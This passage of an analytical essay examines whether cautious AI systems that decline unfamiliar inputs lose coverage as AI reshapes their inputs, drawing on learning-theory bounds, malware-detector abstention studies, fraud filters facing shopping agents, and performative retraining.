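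They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The scrambled data reproduced 81% of the gap the earlier study found between conservatives and liberals. On 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the same procedure fully reproduced an apparent convergence of technical sites after ChatGPT's release. With length held constant, conservatives and liberals on Reddit did converge between 2019 and 2022, but they stopped converging before ChatGPT's release.

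This criticism weakens studies that infer from embeddings alone that whole websites are converging. It doesn't overturn Sourati and colleagues' main result, which concerns the variance of writing complexity, not the similarity of embeddings. A conservative system that used such embeddings to measure how familiar an input is might have the same flaw, and accept or decline inputs because of their length.

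### Why uniform inputs can still be unfamiliar

If the convergence is real, whether it raises coverage depends on where the inputs converge, because variance measures how far texts are from their own average, while a conservative system measures how far they are from its reference set. Suppose a system gives each text a single complexity score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the system accepts texts that score within two standard deviations of the reference set's average. The table shows its coverage as the average score of new texts moves, with the old variance and with half the old variance, which is the upper end of Sourati and colleagues' range.

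| Movement of the average, in standard deviations of the reference set | Coverage with the old spread | Coverage with half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 92% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |

Uniformity raises coverage if the new average is inside the boundary and lowers it if the average has moved outside. If AI mostly makes unusual writing more like the old average, the second premise fails for systems that read text, but if it moves everyone toward a style that was rare in the reference set, uniformity makes the loss of coverage worse. An operator who renews the reference set would benefit from uniformity in either case, because a few hundred examples describe a narrow cluster better than a wide one.

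Inputs can also look familiar while becoming harder to interpret. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published version of Sourati and colleagues' study, reports that computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics after a language model had rewritten the texts. The link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, for example, though the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained. A recruiter's software might accept all these texts as normal but misjudge more applicants, so coverage would hold while selective risk rose. If the software declined low-confidence cases, some of the loss would appear as more abstention, caused by ambiguity rather than novelty.

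### Surroundings rebuilt for machines

People may also change the world to suit AI systems, much as they paved roads for cars. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers should design a new kind of interface for AI agents instead of training agents to use web pages designed for humans and programming interfaces designed for developers. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) also argues that site owners must adapt their pages, because agents still have trouble understanding page structure and completing multi-step tasks.

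There is some evidence that such interfaces help. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) set up four simulated online shops and gave agents the same tasks through different interfaces. Some agents browsed ordinary web pages. Others searched pages collected in advance, called the shop's functions directly, or asked the shop questions in plain language. Averaged over all tasks, F1 was 0.67 for ordinary pages and 0.75–0.77 for the alternatives. F1 measures the quality of the results, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how many inputs a cautious agent would accept.

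Browser makers have begun to build such interfaces. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website present its functions to AI agents as labeled tools, so that an agent can submit a booking form without guessing what each box is for. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, still called it a proposal in October 2026. According to PPC Land, a trial in version 149 of Chrome lets developers test it on live traffic for the first time. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, a discussion group at the main web standards body, says in a note that the specification is a draft and urges comments before its design becomes effectively permanent.

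WebMCP's guidelines would make pages more alike. InfoQ (2026) lists recommended limits of 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output. But early adopters reported that agents still need accurate information about matters such as eligibility, exceptions and when to pass a case to a person. A standard form can make a refund request look the same at every shop even though the shops' refund rules differ. An agent that checks only the form would accept a request that it might decline if it also checked the rules.

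The transition could temporarily lower coverage too. An agent whose reference set consists of pages for human readers may find the new tools atypical, even though they are easier to use. If most sites then settle on one standard, operators only have to make agents familiar with it once. This is the strongest case against the second premise, but it applies only where someone controls the surroundings and has a reason to adapt them. A shop has a reason, since it gains customers by making its pages readable to agents, but a fraudster has no reason to make a forged invoice easy to recognize.

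The second premise is therefore not true of AI deployment in general. It is plausible where new generators or adversaries keep producing unfamiliar inputs, but doubtful where writers converge on familiar prose or site owners adopt a stable standard. Many systems will face both kinds of change at once, so coverage depends on the balance between them.

### A numerical model

A small model makes that balance explicit. It is only an illustration: all its rates are invented, and none of the works above contains it. Let $u$ be the share of inputs that the system declines, so coverage is $1-u$. Each quarter, a share $s$ of the familiar inputs becomes unfamiliar, and operators make a share $r$ of the unfamiliar ones familiar again. The system declines exactly the unfamiliar inputs. The next quarter's value is

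$$u_{\text{next}}=(1-r)u+s(1-u).$$

The first term counts inputs that were unfamiliar and remain so. The second counts those that have just become unfamiliar. The share stops changing when as many inputs leave the unfamiliar group as enter it, which means $ru=s(1-u)$, or

$$u=\frac{s}{r+s}.$$

Suppose the system starts by accepting everything and $s$ is 5%. Without renewal, it keeps 95% of its coverage each quarter, so after 12 quarters it has $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of its original coverage, and it eventually accepts nothing. If $r$ is also 5%, the system ends up declining half its inputs, because each quarter 5% of the familiar half becomes unfamiliar and 5% of the unfamiliar half becomes familiar again. If $r$ is 20%, it ends up declining 20%.

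These cases assume that operators restore a share of the unfamiliar inputs, so they restore more when more are unfamiliar. That is reasonable if unfamiliar inputs come in large groups and one new example can make a whole group familiar. But a team of reviewers may only get through a fixed amount of work. Suppose it can restore 1% of all inputs each quarter, however many are waiting. The familiar share then falls until the quarterly loss is also 1% of all inputs. With $s$ at 5%, the familiar share settles at 20%, and the system declines the other 80% of inputs.

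| Renewal each quarter | Coverage after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 54% | 13% | 0% |
| 1% of all inputs | 85% | 63% | 30% | 20% |
| 5% of unfamiliar inputs | 83% | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| 20% of unfamiliar inputs | 86% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

After one year, the four cases differ by at most five points, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. After three years, the second and third rows are still only a point apart, though one system will end up with 20% coverage and the other with 50%. An operator who sees coverage fall therefore can't tell from the early figures where it will stop, and would have to measure the loss and the renewal separately to find out.

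The uniformity objection fits into the same model. Suppose AI also makes a share $q$ of the unfamiliar inputs familiar each quarter, perhaps because writers adopt a common style or shops adopt a standard interface. Then $u$ settles at $s/(s+r+q)$. With $s$ and $q$ both at 5%, $u$ would settle at 50% even if the system's operators did nothing.

### A plateau and a decline to zero

Coverage falls over time in every row of the table, as the argument concludes, but the practical consequences differ greatly between rows. A system that settles at 80% coverage still does most of its work, and its operator can hire enough people to do the remaining fifth. A system whose coverage keeps falling toward zero is worth less every year, until running it costs more than the work it saves. The four premises support a decline but don't determine how far coverage falls.

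In the proportional model, the plateau depends only on the ratio of renewal to loss. If AI doubled the speed of both the shift and renewal, the system would reach the same plateau sooner. If only the shift sped up, the plateau would fall. With $r$ at 5%, raising $s$ from 5% to 10% lowers the final coverage from 50% to 33%. With the fixed team of reviewers, the same increase lowers it from 20% to 10%. To show that a conservative system becomes useless, rather than just less useful, one would have to show that renewal keeps shrinking relative to the shift or never happens at all.

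A shift can also end. Suppose $s$ is 5% for three years, while websites change to a new standard, and then drops to zero. With $r$ at 5%, coverage falls to 64% and then recovers, reaching about 82% three and a half years later. Without renewal, coverage would fall to 54% and stay there.

Coverage is a share, so it can fall while a system does as much work as before. Suppose a system receives 100 inputs a day and accepts 90. Then AI agents begin to send it 100 more, all unfamiliar. Its coverage falls from 90% to 45%, but it still handles the same 90 cases. The extra 100 are a burden only if someone has to handle them. In the model, by contrast, unfamiliar inputs replace familiar ones, so the system loses work it used to do.

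### When abstaining slows the shift

So far, the shift has continued at the same rate no matter how much the system abstains. If the system's own activity causes the shift, then abstaining should slow it. Let $s$ be 5% times coverage, or $0.05(1-u)$, and keep $r$ at 5%. The system settles where

$$0.05u=0.05(1-u)^2,$$

which gives $u=(3-\sqrt5)/2$, or 38%. With a constant shift of 5%, the figure was 50%. As the system withdraws, it disturbs its surroundings less, and renewal has less to catch up with.

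Without renewal ($r = 0$), this damping only slows the decline in coverage. Coverage would be about 33% after ten years, compared with 13% under a constant shift, and it would keep falling toward zero at a decreasing rate because any activity still causes some shift.

The damping also weakens when other AI systems cause part of the shift. Suppose they make another 5% of familiar inputs unfamiliar each quarter, so $s=0.05(1-u)+0.05$. The cautious system then eventually declines 59% of inputs. Even if it caused no shift itself, it would still decline 50%, so abstaining can reduce only the remaining nine percentage points.

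In practice, the damping may be weaker still, because job applicants may tailor their applications to screening software even when it declines to judge them. The damping is strongest where a system changes its inputs by acting and a person handles the cases it declines.

### Costs that bold systems impose on cautious ones

A bold system acts on nearly everything it receives, which changes the inputs of other systems and reduces the coverage of the cautious ones. In the model, the cautious system declines 38% of its inputs when it is alone and 59% when the others keep acting regardless. If the others abstained as often as it does, the total shift would be $0.10(1-u)$, and its abstention rate would settle at 50%. The others' boldness therefore reduces its coverage by nine percentage points, while the bold systems lose none.

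A smaller operator has even less influence. If it caused only a tenth of the potential 10% shift and the bold systems caused the rest, its rate of declining would settle at 65%, compared with 67% if it had no influence on the inputs at all. Its restraint lowers the rate by only two points, so it has little reason to abstain for the sake of a more stable environment.

Bold systems may also take customers from a conservative one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition can push companies to put low costs and early release before safety. They cite Boeing, which chose unsafe designs for its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. A conservative AI system faces a milder version of this pressure every time it declines a case that a rival would accept. The rival looks more useful, at least until its errors become visible. Some of the conservative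 system's abstentions may also be due to changes that the rival caused.

The cautious operator can respond by loosening its threshold. Its coverage rises at once because the system accepts inputs it used to decline, but the system then causes more shift itself. Operators that kept their old thresholds now decline more unfamiliar inputs, which gives them a stronger reason to loosen their thresholds too.

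## Whether unfamiliar inputs lead to more abstention

The third premise is that a conservative system abstains on atypical inputs. Designers intend this, but real systems judge familiarity with an imperfect score, so they abstain on some inputs the model would have handled well and accept some atypical ones it gets wrong. Learning theory sets limits on how often a system must abstain after a shift to keep its errors low, and tests of malware detectors over several years show roughly how often real systems abstain.

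### How much abstention a shift can force

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that trains on labeled examples from one distribution, $P$, and then receives a batch of unlabeled inputs from another, $Q$. It can classify each input or abstain. The setting is unrestricted covariate shift, meaning that $Q$ can be any distribution but the correct label for each input stays the same.

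In *PQ learning*, the learner must make few errors on the new inputs and decline few inputs of the old kind. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) points out that without the second condition, a learner could avoid all errors by declining everything. Operators would prefer a guarantee of few abstentions on the new inputs, but no learner can give one, because the new distribution $Q$ may have nothing in common with the old distribution $P$.

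The theory can still limit how much abstention increases. If $\text{rej}_P$ and $\text{rej}_Q$ are the shares of old and new inputs that the system declines, then

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+|P-Q|_{TV}.$$

The last term is the *total variation distance*, the smallest share of inputs from $P$ that one would have to replace to get $Q$. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds because each replaced input can add at most one abstention.

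The dog classifier from earlier accepted 90% of summer photographs and 20% of photographs with snow. Raising the share with snow from 10% to 50% replaces 40% of the photographs. The classifier declined 17% of photographs before the change, so it can decline at most 57% afterward, and it declines 45%.

The bound is therefore an upper limit on abstention. A shift of 40% doesn't have to reduce coverage by 40 points, although the worst case can happen. In an example from Kalai and Kanade's paper, a straight line through the center of a plane separates two classes. The training data contain only two points, on opposite sides of the center. New inputs are equally likely to be either of those points or either of two other opposite points. The old labels give no information about the second pair, because turning the line can swap their classes without changing the first pair's. A guess would get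 both new points right or both wrong. To guarantee few errors, the learner has to abstain on half of its inputs, which equals the total variation distance.

A shift can also be total without forcing any abstention. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss rules in which a number belongs to a class if it lies inside some unknown interval. Suppose a vaccine keeps only within a certain temperature range, and tests have shown that it survives at 3°C and 7°C but spoils at 1°C and 10°C. A system can safely reject an untested batch stored at 15°C, because any range that includes 3°C and 15°C also includes 10°C. It can't judge a batch stored at 8°C. The distance from the tested cases would be 1 whether every new batch had been stored at 15°C or at 8°C, but the system could judge every batch in the first case and would have to decline every batch in the second.

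A system that measures only how far an input is from known cases would also decline the batches at 15°C. This is cautious, but it reduces coverage more than the theory requires.

### The price of a blind spot

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on both kinds of failure. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a smaller amount, $\alpha$. Their method can keep the expected cost per input to at most

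$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labeled examples and of unlabeled new inputs, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is. For intervals, $d$ is 2. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning from limited data. The first is the most that the shift can add, and it equals the cost of declining every replaced input.

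Suppose 10% of new inputs fall in a region that the training data doesn't cover, and the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for declining. The shift then adds at most 0.01 to the average penalty per input, equivalent to one error in every hundred inputs. The method doesn't require the location of the uncovered region. It selects which inputs to decline by minimizing the highest penalty possible under any rule that fits the labeled examples.

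A finer version of the bound distinguishes inputs that are new from inputs that have only become more common. If no input is more than $k$ times as common as before, the first term disappears and the second grows by a factor of $k$. In the example, photographs with snow became five times as common, so $k$ is 5. The learner would need about five times as many labeled photographs for the same guarantee, but the shift wouldn't force it to decline more photographs. The fixed classifier lost 28 points of coverage because it had learned too little about snow, and that part of the loss can be avoided if someone supplies the labels.

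### What the guarantees assume

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second classifier that gives the same answers on the labeled examples but different answers on many of the new inputs, and declines the inputs where the two differ. It repeats this search until it can't find another. Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, which can force a system to decline everything, Rejectron ignores classifiers that differ from the first on only a few new inputs.

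The theorem needs a lot of data to give a strong guarantee. For intervals, with 10,000 labeled examples and as many unlabeled new inputs, it guarantees with 99% probability that the system answers at most 26% of new inputs wrongly and declines at most 13% of old ones. With a million of each, the figures are about 3% and 1.5%. These are worst-case limits, and a real system would usually do better. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of rules, halving the combined rate of errors and needless abstentions takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many when there is no shift.

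Rejectron also has to process the new inputs as a group. Spammers trying to get explicit images past a filter need only one image that it misclassifies, which they can then send thousands of times. A filter that classifies images one by one will accept every copy, however strict its threshold, and its coverage won't fall. An algorithm that processes a whole day's images together can detect the suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a version of this algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. It abstained mostly on capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it classified.

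Computation may be an obstacle even with enough data. Kalai and Kanade's paper on efficiency considers rules of the form "A and B and C", which are easy to learn when the input distribution doesn't shift. An efficient PQ learning method for these rules would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so such a method is unlikely to appear soon.

These bounds assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which is their most important assumption for self-induced shift. When doctors act on a sepsis warning, patients with the same data have different outcomes than before, so none of the bounds applies. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a change in the law makes a previously legal image illegal.

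### Thirty months of malware detection

Android malware detectors are a useful test because part of the drift in their inputs is self-induced. Attackers rewrite malicious apps to get past detectors, many of which use machine learning. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, also attribute drift to changes in harmless apps and to features that don't stay informative for long. They don't measure how much each cause contributes, and attackers would rewrite some apps even if only human analysts were looking for malware. The results therefore concern how systems react to drift in general.

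Two earlier projects shaped this kind of test. TESSERACT, by Pendlebury and colleagues in 2019, established that detectors should be trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, because mixing the two makes detectors look better than they are. It also treated declined apps as a drawback, since they have to stay in quarantine. Transcendent, by Barbero and colleagues in 2022, declines an app if it fits poorly with labeled examples of its predicted class. Its developers set the thresholds to get the best results they could while declining less than 15% of apps in a calibration set. According to Herzog and colleagues, the system's rate of declining apps rose above the calibrated level once the apps drifted. That result supports the third premise, but the three works are not independent, because Cavallaro helped write all of them.

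Herzog and colleagues call their framework AURORA. Their main dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malicious. An app counts as malware if at least two of the antivirus engines on the website VirusTotal flag it. Herzog and colleagues first trained detectors on 67,953 labeled apps from 2021. Each month for the next three years, the detectors classified that month's apps and were then trained on the labels of the 400 they had classified with the least confidence. The first six months were used to set thresholds and the remaining 30 for testing.

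The researchers tested ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent. Two of the detectors had two ways of scoring uncertainty, so there were 16 scores. They ran each five times with different random seeds.

They measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and a detector flags 80 apps, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is about 44%. A detector that flagged nothing would classify 90% of the apps correctly, but its F1 would be 0.

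Every detector got worse on Hypercube, even with 400 new labels a month. Their F1 scores fell by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points a month. At a steady rate, they would lose 23 to 47 points from the first test month to the last. A detector called DRMD had the best average F1 over the whole period, at only 43.5%.

### Whether the detectors declined more

If abstention rose with unfamiliarity, detectors failing this badly should have declined to classify more and more apps. Herzog and colleagues tested this by simulating a system that refers its most uncertain cases to an analyst instead of classifying them. At the start of each month, they reset the threshold to the level that would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

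With 13 of the 16 scores, detectors referred fewer apps than the quota. By these scores, each new month's apps were no more unusual than those from the previous six months. With HCC-PL, one of the other three, detectors referred an average of 16.2% of apps, against a quota of 11.7%, and the excess grew over time.

Some of the shortfall arose because fewer apps arrived. Monthly arrivals fell from 5,600 to 1,700 during the test, so a threshold based on earlier, busier months would refer fewer than 400 apps a month even if the distribution of scores hadn't changed. If arrivals had fallen at a steady rate, an unchanged distribution would have produced about 350 referrals a month, close to the median of 358 across the 16 scores. The result is therefore good evidence that most detectors didn't rate new apps as stranger than earlier ones, but poor evidence that they rated them as more familiar.

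A threshold that changes every month also hides gradual change, because it adapts to recent scores. A fixed threshold tests the argument better. In an appendix, Herzog and colleagues report results for thresholds set on the first half of 2022 and kept unchanged until the end of 2024. The table gives seven of the 16 scores. "Change in F1" compares F1 on the apps that the detector accepted with F1 on all apps.

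| Score | Referrals a month, fixed threshold | Change in F1, in points | Referrals a month, monthly reset | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC-PL | 1,159 | +14.6 | 570 | +4.1 |
| CADE-MSP | 775 | −31.9 | 993 | −35.5 |
| Random Forest | 415 | −13.3 | 396 | −13.0 |
| CCE (DeepDrebin) | 288 | +5.8 | 397 | +7.0 |
| HCC-MSP | 145 | −2.6 | 352 | −13.3 |
| DRMD | 126 | +0.9 | 365 | +0.1 |
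| DeepDrebin | 104 | −2.4 | 333 | −7.4 |

HCC-PL behaved as the argument predicts. It initially referred fewer than a tenth of the apps, but over the whole test it referred 38% of them. Random Forest referred 415 apps a month, which was also a growing share because there were fewer apps to refer. With the other 13 scores, detectors referred fewer than 400 apps a month.

These counts aren't rates either. A detector that always referred 7% of apps would refer about 400 in a month with 5,600 arrivals and about 120 in a month with 1,700. The dataset's totals imply that a constant share would have averaged at least about 150 referrals a month. The referral counts for several scores are close to or above that figure, so their share may have been steady or rising. The counts for DeepDrebin and DRMD are clearly below it, so they referred a shrinking share of apps while their F1 fell by about a point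 a month.

The two HCC rows are the most informative because they come from the same models with the same predictions. HCC-MSP uses only the model's confidence. HCC-PL also compares each app with the 1,023 labeled apps nearest to it in the model's internal representation, which makes it much more like the conservative systems in the argument. With HCC-PL, the system declined eight times as many apps. The way a system measures familiarity can therefore determine whether its coverage collapses, even if nothing else about the system or its inputs differs.

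However, measuring distance isn't enough on its own. Another score, CADE-OOD, is based on an app's distance from the center of the nearest known group and measures how unusual that distance is. With a fixed threshold, it led to only 196 referrals a month, fewer than half the quota.

The fixed-threshold test differs from the argument in that the detectors kept learning from 400 new labels a month, so people were still renewing the reference set while the threshold stayed fixed. Retraining may also change the score a model gives the same app, and a threshold chosen for the old scores may not suit the new ones. The test can't show what would have happened if the operators had also frozen the models.

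### Confident mistakes

Detectors that kept accepting apps as their F1 fell were making mistakes without any warning. Herzog and colleagues measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. Even with the best score, a month's 400 most uncertain apps included only 30.6% of that month's errors, so the detector would have accepted the other 69%. A random choice of 400 apps would have included 11.7%.

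Most scores also became worse over time at separating wrong answers from right ones. Failure AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Between the first and last six months, DRMD fell from 0.74 to 0.62. HCC-PL, the score that led to the most referrals, fell from 0.62 to 0.48, so it no longer separated its model's mistakes from its correct answers.

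In some detectors, the most confident answers were among the least accurate. CADE-OOD's most trusted 1% of predictions were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. A stricter threshold would make such a system both less useful and less accurate.

HCC-PL could improve F1 so much without identifying errors because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that are correctly passed. A system can decline thousands of these without lowering F1, but declining correctly flagged malware does lower it. The change in F1 therefore depends heavily on which kind of app a score makes the detector decline. With the monthly reset, abstaining lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 scores. All four versions of Transcendent gained 6 to 7 points, but their F1 fell about as fast as that of the detectors they were built on.

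CADE-MSP's very large loss is less meaningful. The method gave many apps identical scores, which made it hard for any threshold to meet the quota. In some months it accepted fewer than 20 apps, and the researchers left those months out.

### Datasets without a decline

Hypercube may be an unusually hard case. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older datasets and did not see the same steep decline.

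| Dataset | Months tested | Change in F1 per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 30, from 2022 to 2024 | −1.61 to −0.81 |
| Transcendent | 35, from 2015 to 2018 | −0.55 to +0.14 |
| APIGraph | 65, from 2013 to 2018 | −0.01 to +0.12 |
| AndroZoo | 17, from 2020 to 2021 | mostly positive |

The first row is for 400 labels a month, and the others combine results for 50, 100, 200 and 400. On APIGraph, DeepDrebin with 400 labels a month had an F1 of 92.8%. It declined 10.7% of apps, close to the quota's 11.8%, with almost no trend over more than five years. Attackers were adapting in those years too, so adaptation doesn't always make inputs unfamiliar faster than a few hundred labels a month can correct.

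The comparison doesn't show why the decline was steeper on Hypercube. That dataset is newer, has a realistic share of malware, and takes its harmless and malicious apps from the same market. The training procedures also differed. Any of these differences could have contributed, and since the datasets cover different years, the apps in Hypercube may also have changed faster.

High F1 doesn't guarantee that a system can still detect its own errors. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator tracking only F1 would have missed that the detector was getting worse at determining when to abstain.

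### Declining too much and noticing too little

The malware results combine two failures that need to be treated separately in this argument. A system can decline unfamiliar inputs that it would have classified correctly, which reduces coverage. It can also fail to detect that inputs are unfamiliar and make *silent errors*, wrong answers that nobody reviews because the system was confident.

Suppose 300 of a system's 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar. Its model would get 40% of these wrong, but only 2% of the familiar ones. The table compares a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs with one that flags 20%. Both accept all familiar inputs.

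| | Notices 90% | Notices 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs declined | 270 | 60 |
| Declined inputs that the model had right | 162 | 36 |
| Wrong answers among accepted inputs | 26 | 110 |
| Coverage | 73% | 94% |
| Selective risk | 3.6% | 11.7% |

The third premise describes the first column. In the second column, a system designed to be conservative has lost its safeguard, and it looks more useful than the system that is working properly. An operator can read coverage from the system's logs but can measure selective risk only after someone checks the answers. Steady coverage can therefore mean either that the inputs are still familiar or that the system is failing to detect unfamiliar ones.

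The argument predicts falling coverage only for systems that detect novelty well, and most detectors did not do so on Hypercube. With such weak detectors, wide deployment of AI would be more likely to cause unnoticed errors than a loss of usefulness, which is worse for anyone who relied on the safeguard.

Excess abstention can still be harmful because it may fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial software that classified gender from photographs and was highly inaccurate on darker-skinned faces, probably because it had learned mostly from lighter-skinned ones. If the software abstained more often on darker-skinned faces, it would make fewer errors but treat darker-skinned people unequally in another way. The researchers instead recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning for the task at all.

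### Shops that turn away AI shoppers

Online shopping is a more direct example of self-induced shift. Shops' fraud filters learned to recognize human customers and treat automated ones as suspicious, but customers now send AI agents to buy things for them. An agent making a legitimate purchase moves through a shop's pages much like the bots the filters were built to stop.

In April 2026, Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants deal with disputed payments, warned that fraud filters were declining legitimate purchases by AI agents (Financial IT, *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Chargebacks911 Prevents False Declines as Agentic Commerce Scales* is based on a press release the company issued the same day, so the two reports are effectively one source. Chargebacks911 sells tools for this problem, so it has a reason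 to emphasize it. Neither report gives a measured rate of wrongly declined purchases.

Such a rate would be hard to measure. A shop learns that it accepted a fraudulent purchase when the cardholder disputes the charge, but no dispute follows when it declines an honest one, as Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* points out. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which correct answers become known only for inputs that the system accepted. A filter that turned away every AI agent would have an excellent record on the purchases it let through. To find out how many honest purchases it was losing, a shop would have to accept some suspicious ones and wait to see which were disputed.

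Filters can also fail by letting fraud through. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* reports research in which honest and malicious agents had identical technical characteristics, and neither kind identified itself. If that's right, a filter that relies on those characteristics can't separate the two at any threshold, and blocking more fraudulent agents means turning away more honest ones. According to E-Commerce Times, agents may cause both more false declines and more undetected fraud, because the behavioral signals that filters rely on are missing. Some agents also test a filter's limits, such as the number of purchases allowed per hour, and then stay just below them.

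Whether a declined purchase counts as abstention depends on the filter. A filter that holds an odd purchase for a person to review is abstaining. One that blocks it because the buyer behaves like a bot is giving a confident answer, which is wrong if the buyer is an honest agent. The shop loses the sale either way, but more reviewers would help in the first case, while the second would require a filter that no longer treats automation itself as evidence of fraud.

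These reports make the third premise plausible for fraud filters and describe a shift that AI clearly caused, but they don't establish how often it happens. The malware tests measured abstention carefully but couldn't isolate AI's contribution to the drift. So none of the evidence here both attributes a shift to AI and carefully measures its effect on abstention.

### Extending a concept to new cases

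A system can recognize that an input is unfamiliar without declining it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who co-founded Aligned AI, proposes that the system should try to work out how its concept applies to the new case, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. This is a response to *model splintering*, his term for cases where features that always occurred together in training no longer do so in a new setting. In the tank parable, a Soviet tank under clouds appears without the weather that accompanied it in training, and the system has to determine whether its concept should follow the vehicle or the weather.

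Such a system could start with Rejectron's method, which finds a rival rule that fits all the old labels but classifies many new inputs differently. The rival rule is a second way to extend the concept. Rejectron declines the inputs on which the two rules differ, but a system that extrapolates could instead ask a person which rule is right, as in inductive ambiguity identification. A single answer might settle thousands of inputs. If this worked reliably, the third premise would matter much less, because unfamiliar inputs would lead to a few questions instead of a lasting loss of coverage.

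The main difficulty is that the old labels often don't determine how to classify new inputs. In Kalai and Kanade's example with two pairs of points, reasoning about the first pair can't reveal the classes of the second. They also note that no method can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary new inputs without abstaining. Extrapolation needs additional information, either from a person or from an assumption about which extensions are natural. The number of possible extensions can also grow quickly. If the features in each of ten pairs stop agreeing, independently of the other pairs, there are 1,024 ways to choose one feature from each pair, although ten well-chosen questions could determine the right choices.

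Sometimes no answer exists yet. Before AI agents, the person who clicked "buy" was normally the person who wanted the goods, so shops didn't need to decide whether the click or the wish to buy made a purchase legitimate. Suppose an agent has a general instruction to keep the kitchen stocked and orders an expensive coffee machine. Customers, shops and banks have to settle among themselves whether its owner authorized that purchase. A system can point out the question, but it can't learn the answer from past purchases.

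A wrong extrapolation is also harder to catch than a wrong guess about a single input, because once the system has extended its concept, it treats the new cases as familiar and stops flagging them. Its coverage recovers, but it repeats any mistake in the extension on every input of that kind without warning. Requiring a person to approve each extension before the system acts on it would preserve the safeguard, but that person would have to understand the new cases well enough to notice when an extension is wrong.

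## Retraining on the changed inputs

When a system's coverage falls, its operator can retrain it by fitting a new model to recent data and replacing the old one. Inputs that were unlike the old model's training data may be similar to the new model's, but the new model may shift the inputs again. Whether the retraining ever ends depends on how strongly the model affects the inputs and whether the operator learns the correct answers for inputs that the system declined.

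### Repeated risk minimization

Perdomo and colleagues analyze the simplest version of this process, *repeated risk minimization*. An operator deploys a model with parameters $\theta_t$. People react to it, so the inputs and their correct answers now follow the distribution $D(\theta_t)$. The operator collects these data and looks for the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss on them:

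$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is an input with its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the loss. The operator then deploys $\theta_{t+1}$, people react to that model, and the cycle repeats. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Whether the cycle reaches a stable model depends on three constants. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. The second, $\beta$, measures how smooth the loss is: its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or the data. The third, $\gamma$, measures how sharply the loss curves upward. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

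Suppose two models differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. A bowl's lowest point moves less in response to such a tilt if its sides are steep, and here it moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that results from retraining on the data that $\theta$ produced, then

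$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert_2\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and every retraining brings the current model closer to it. At a ratio of 0.5, a model that starts 10 units away from the stable model gets within 0.1 units after seven retrainings. At 0.9, it may need 44. If each round takes three months, seven rounds take 21 months and 44 could take 11 years, so a guarantee of convergence is of little use to an operator when the ratio is close to 1.

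Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, a bit like a road that fills up only when it is forecast to be clear. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and never reaches one half, the best constant prediction. In another example, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, and retraining can alternate between two extremes however little the predictions affect the data.

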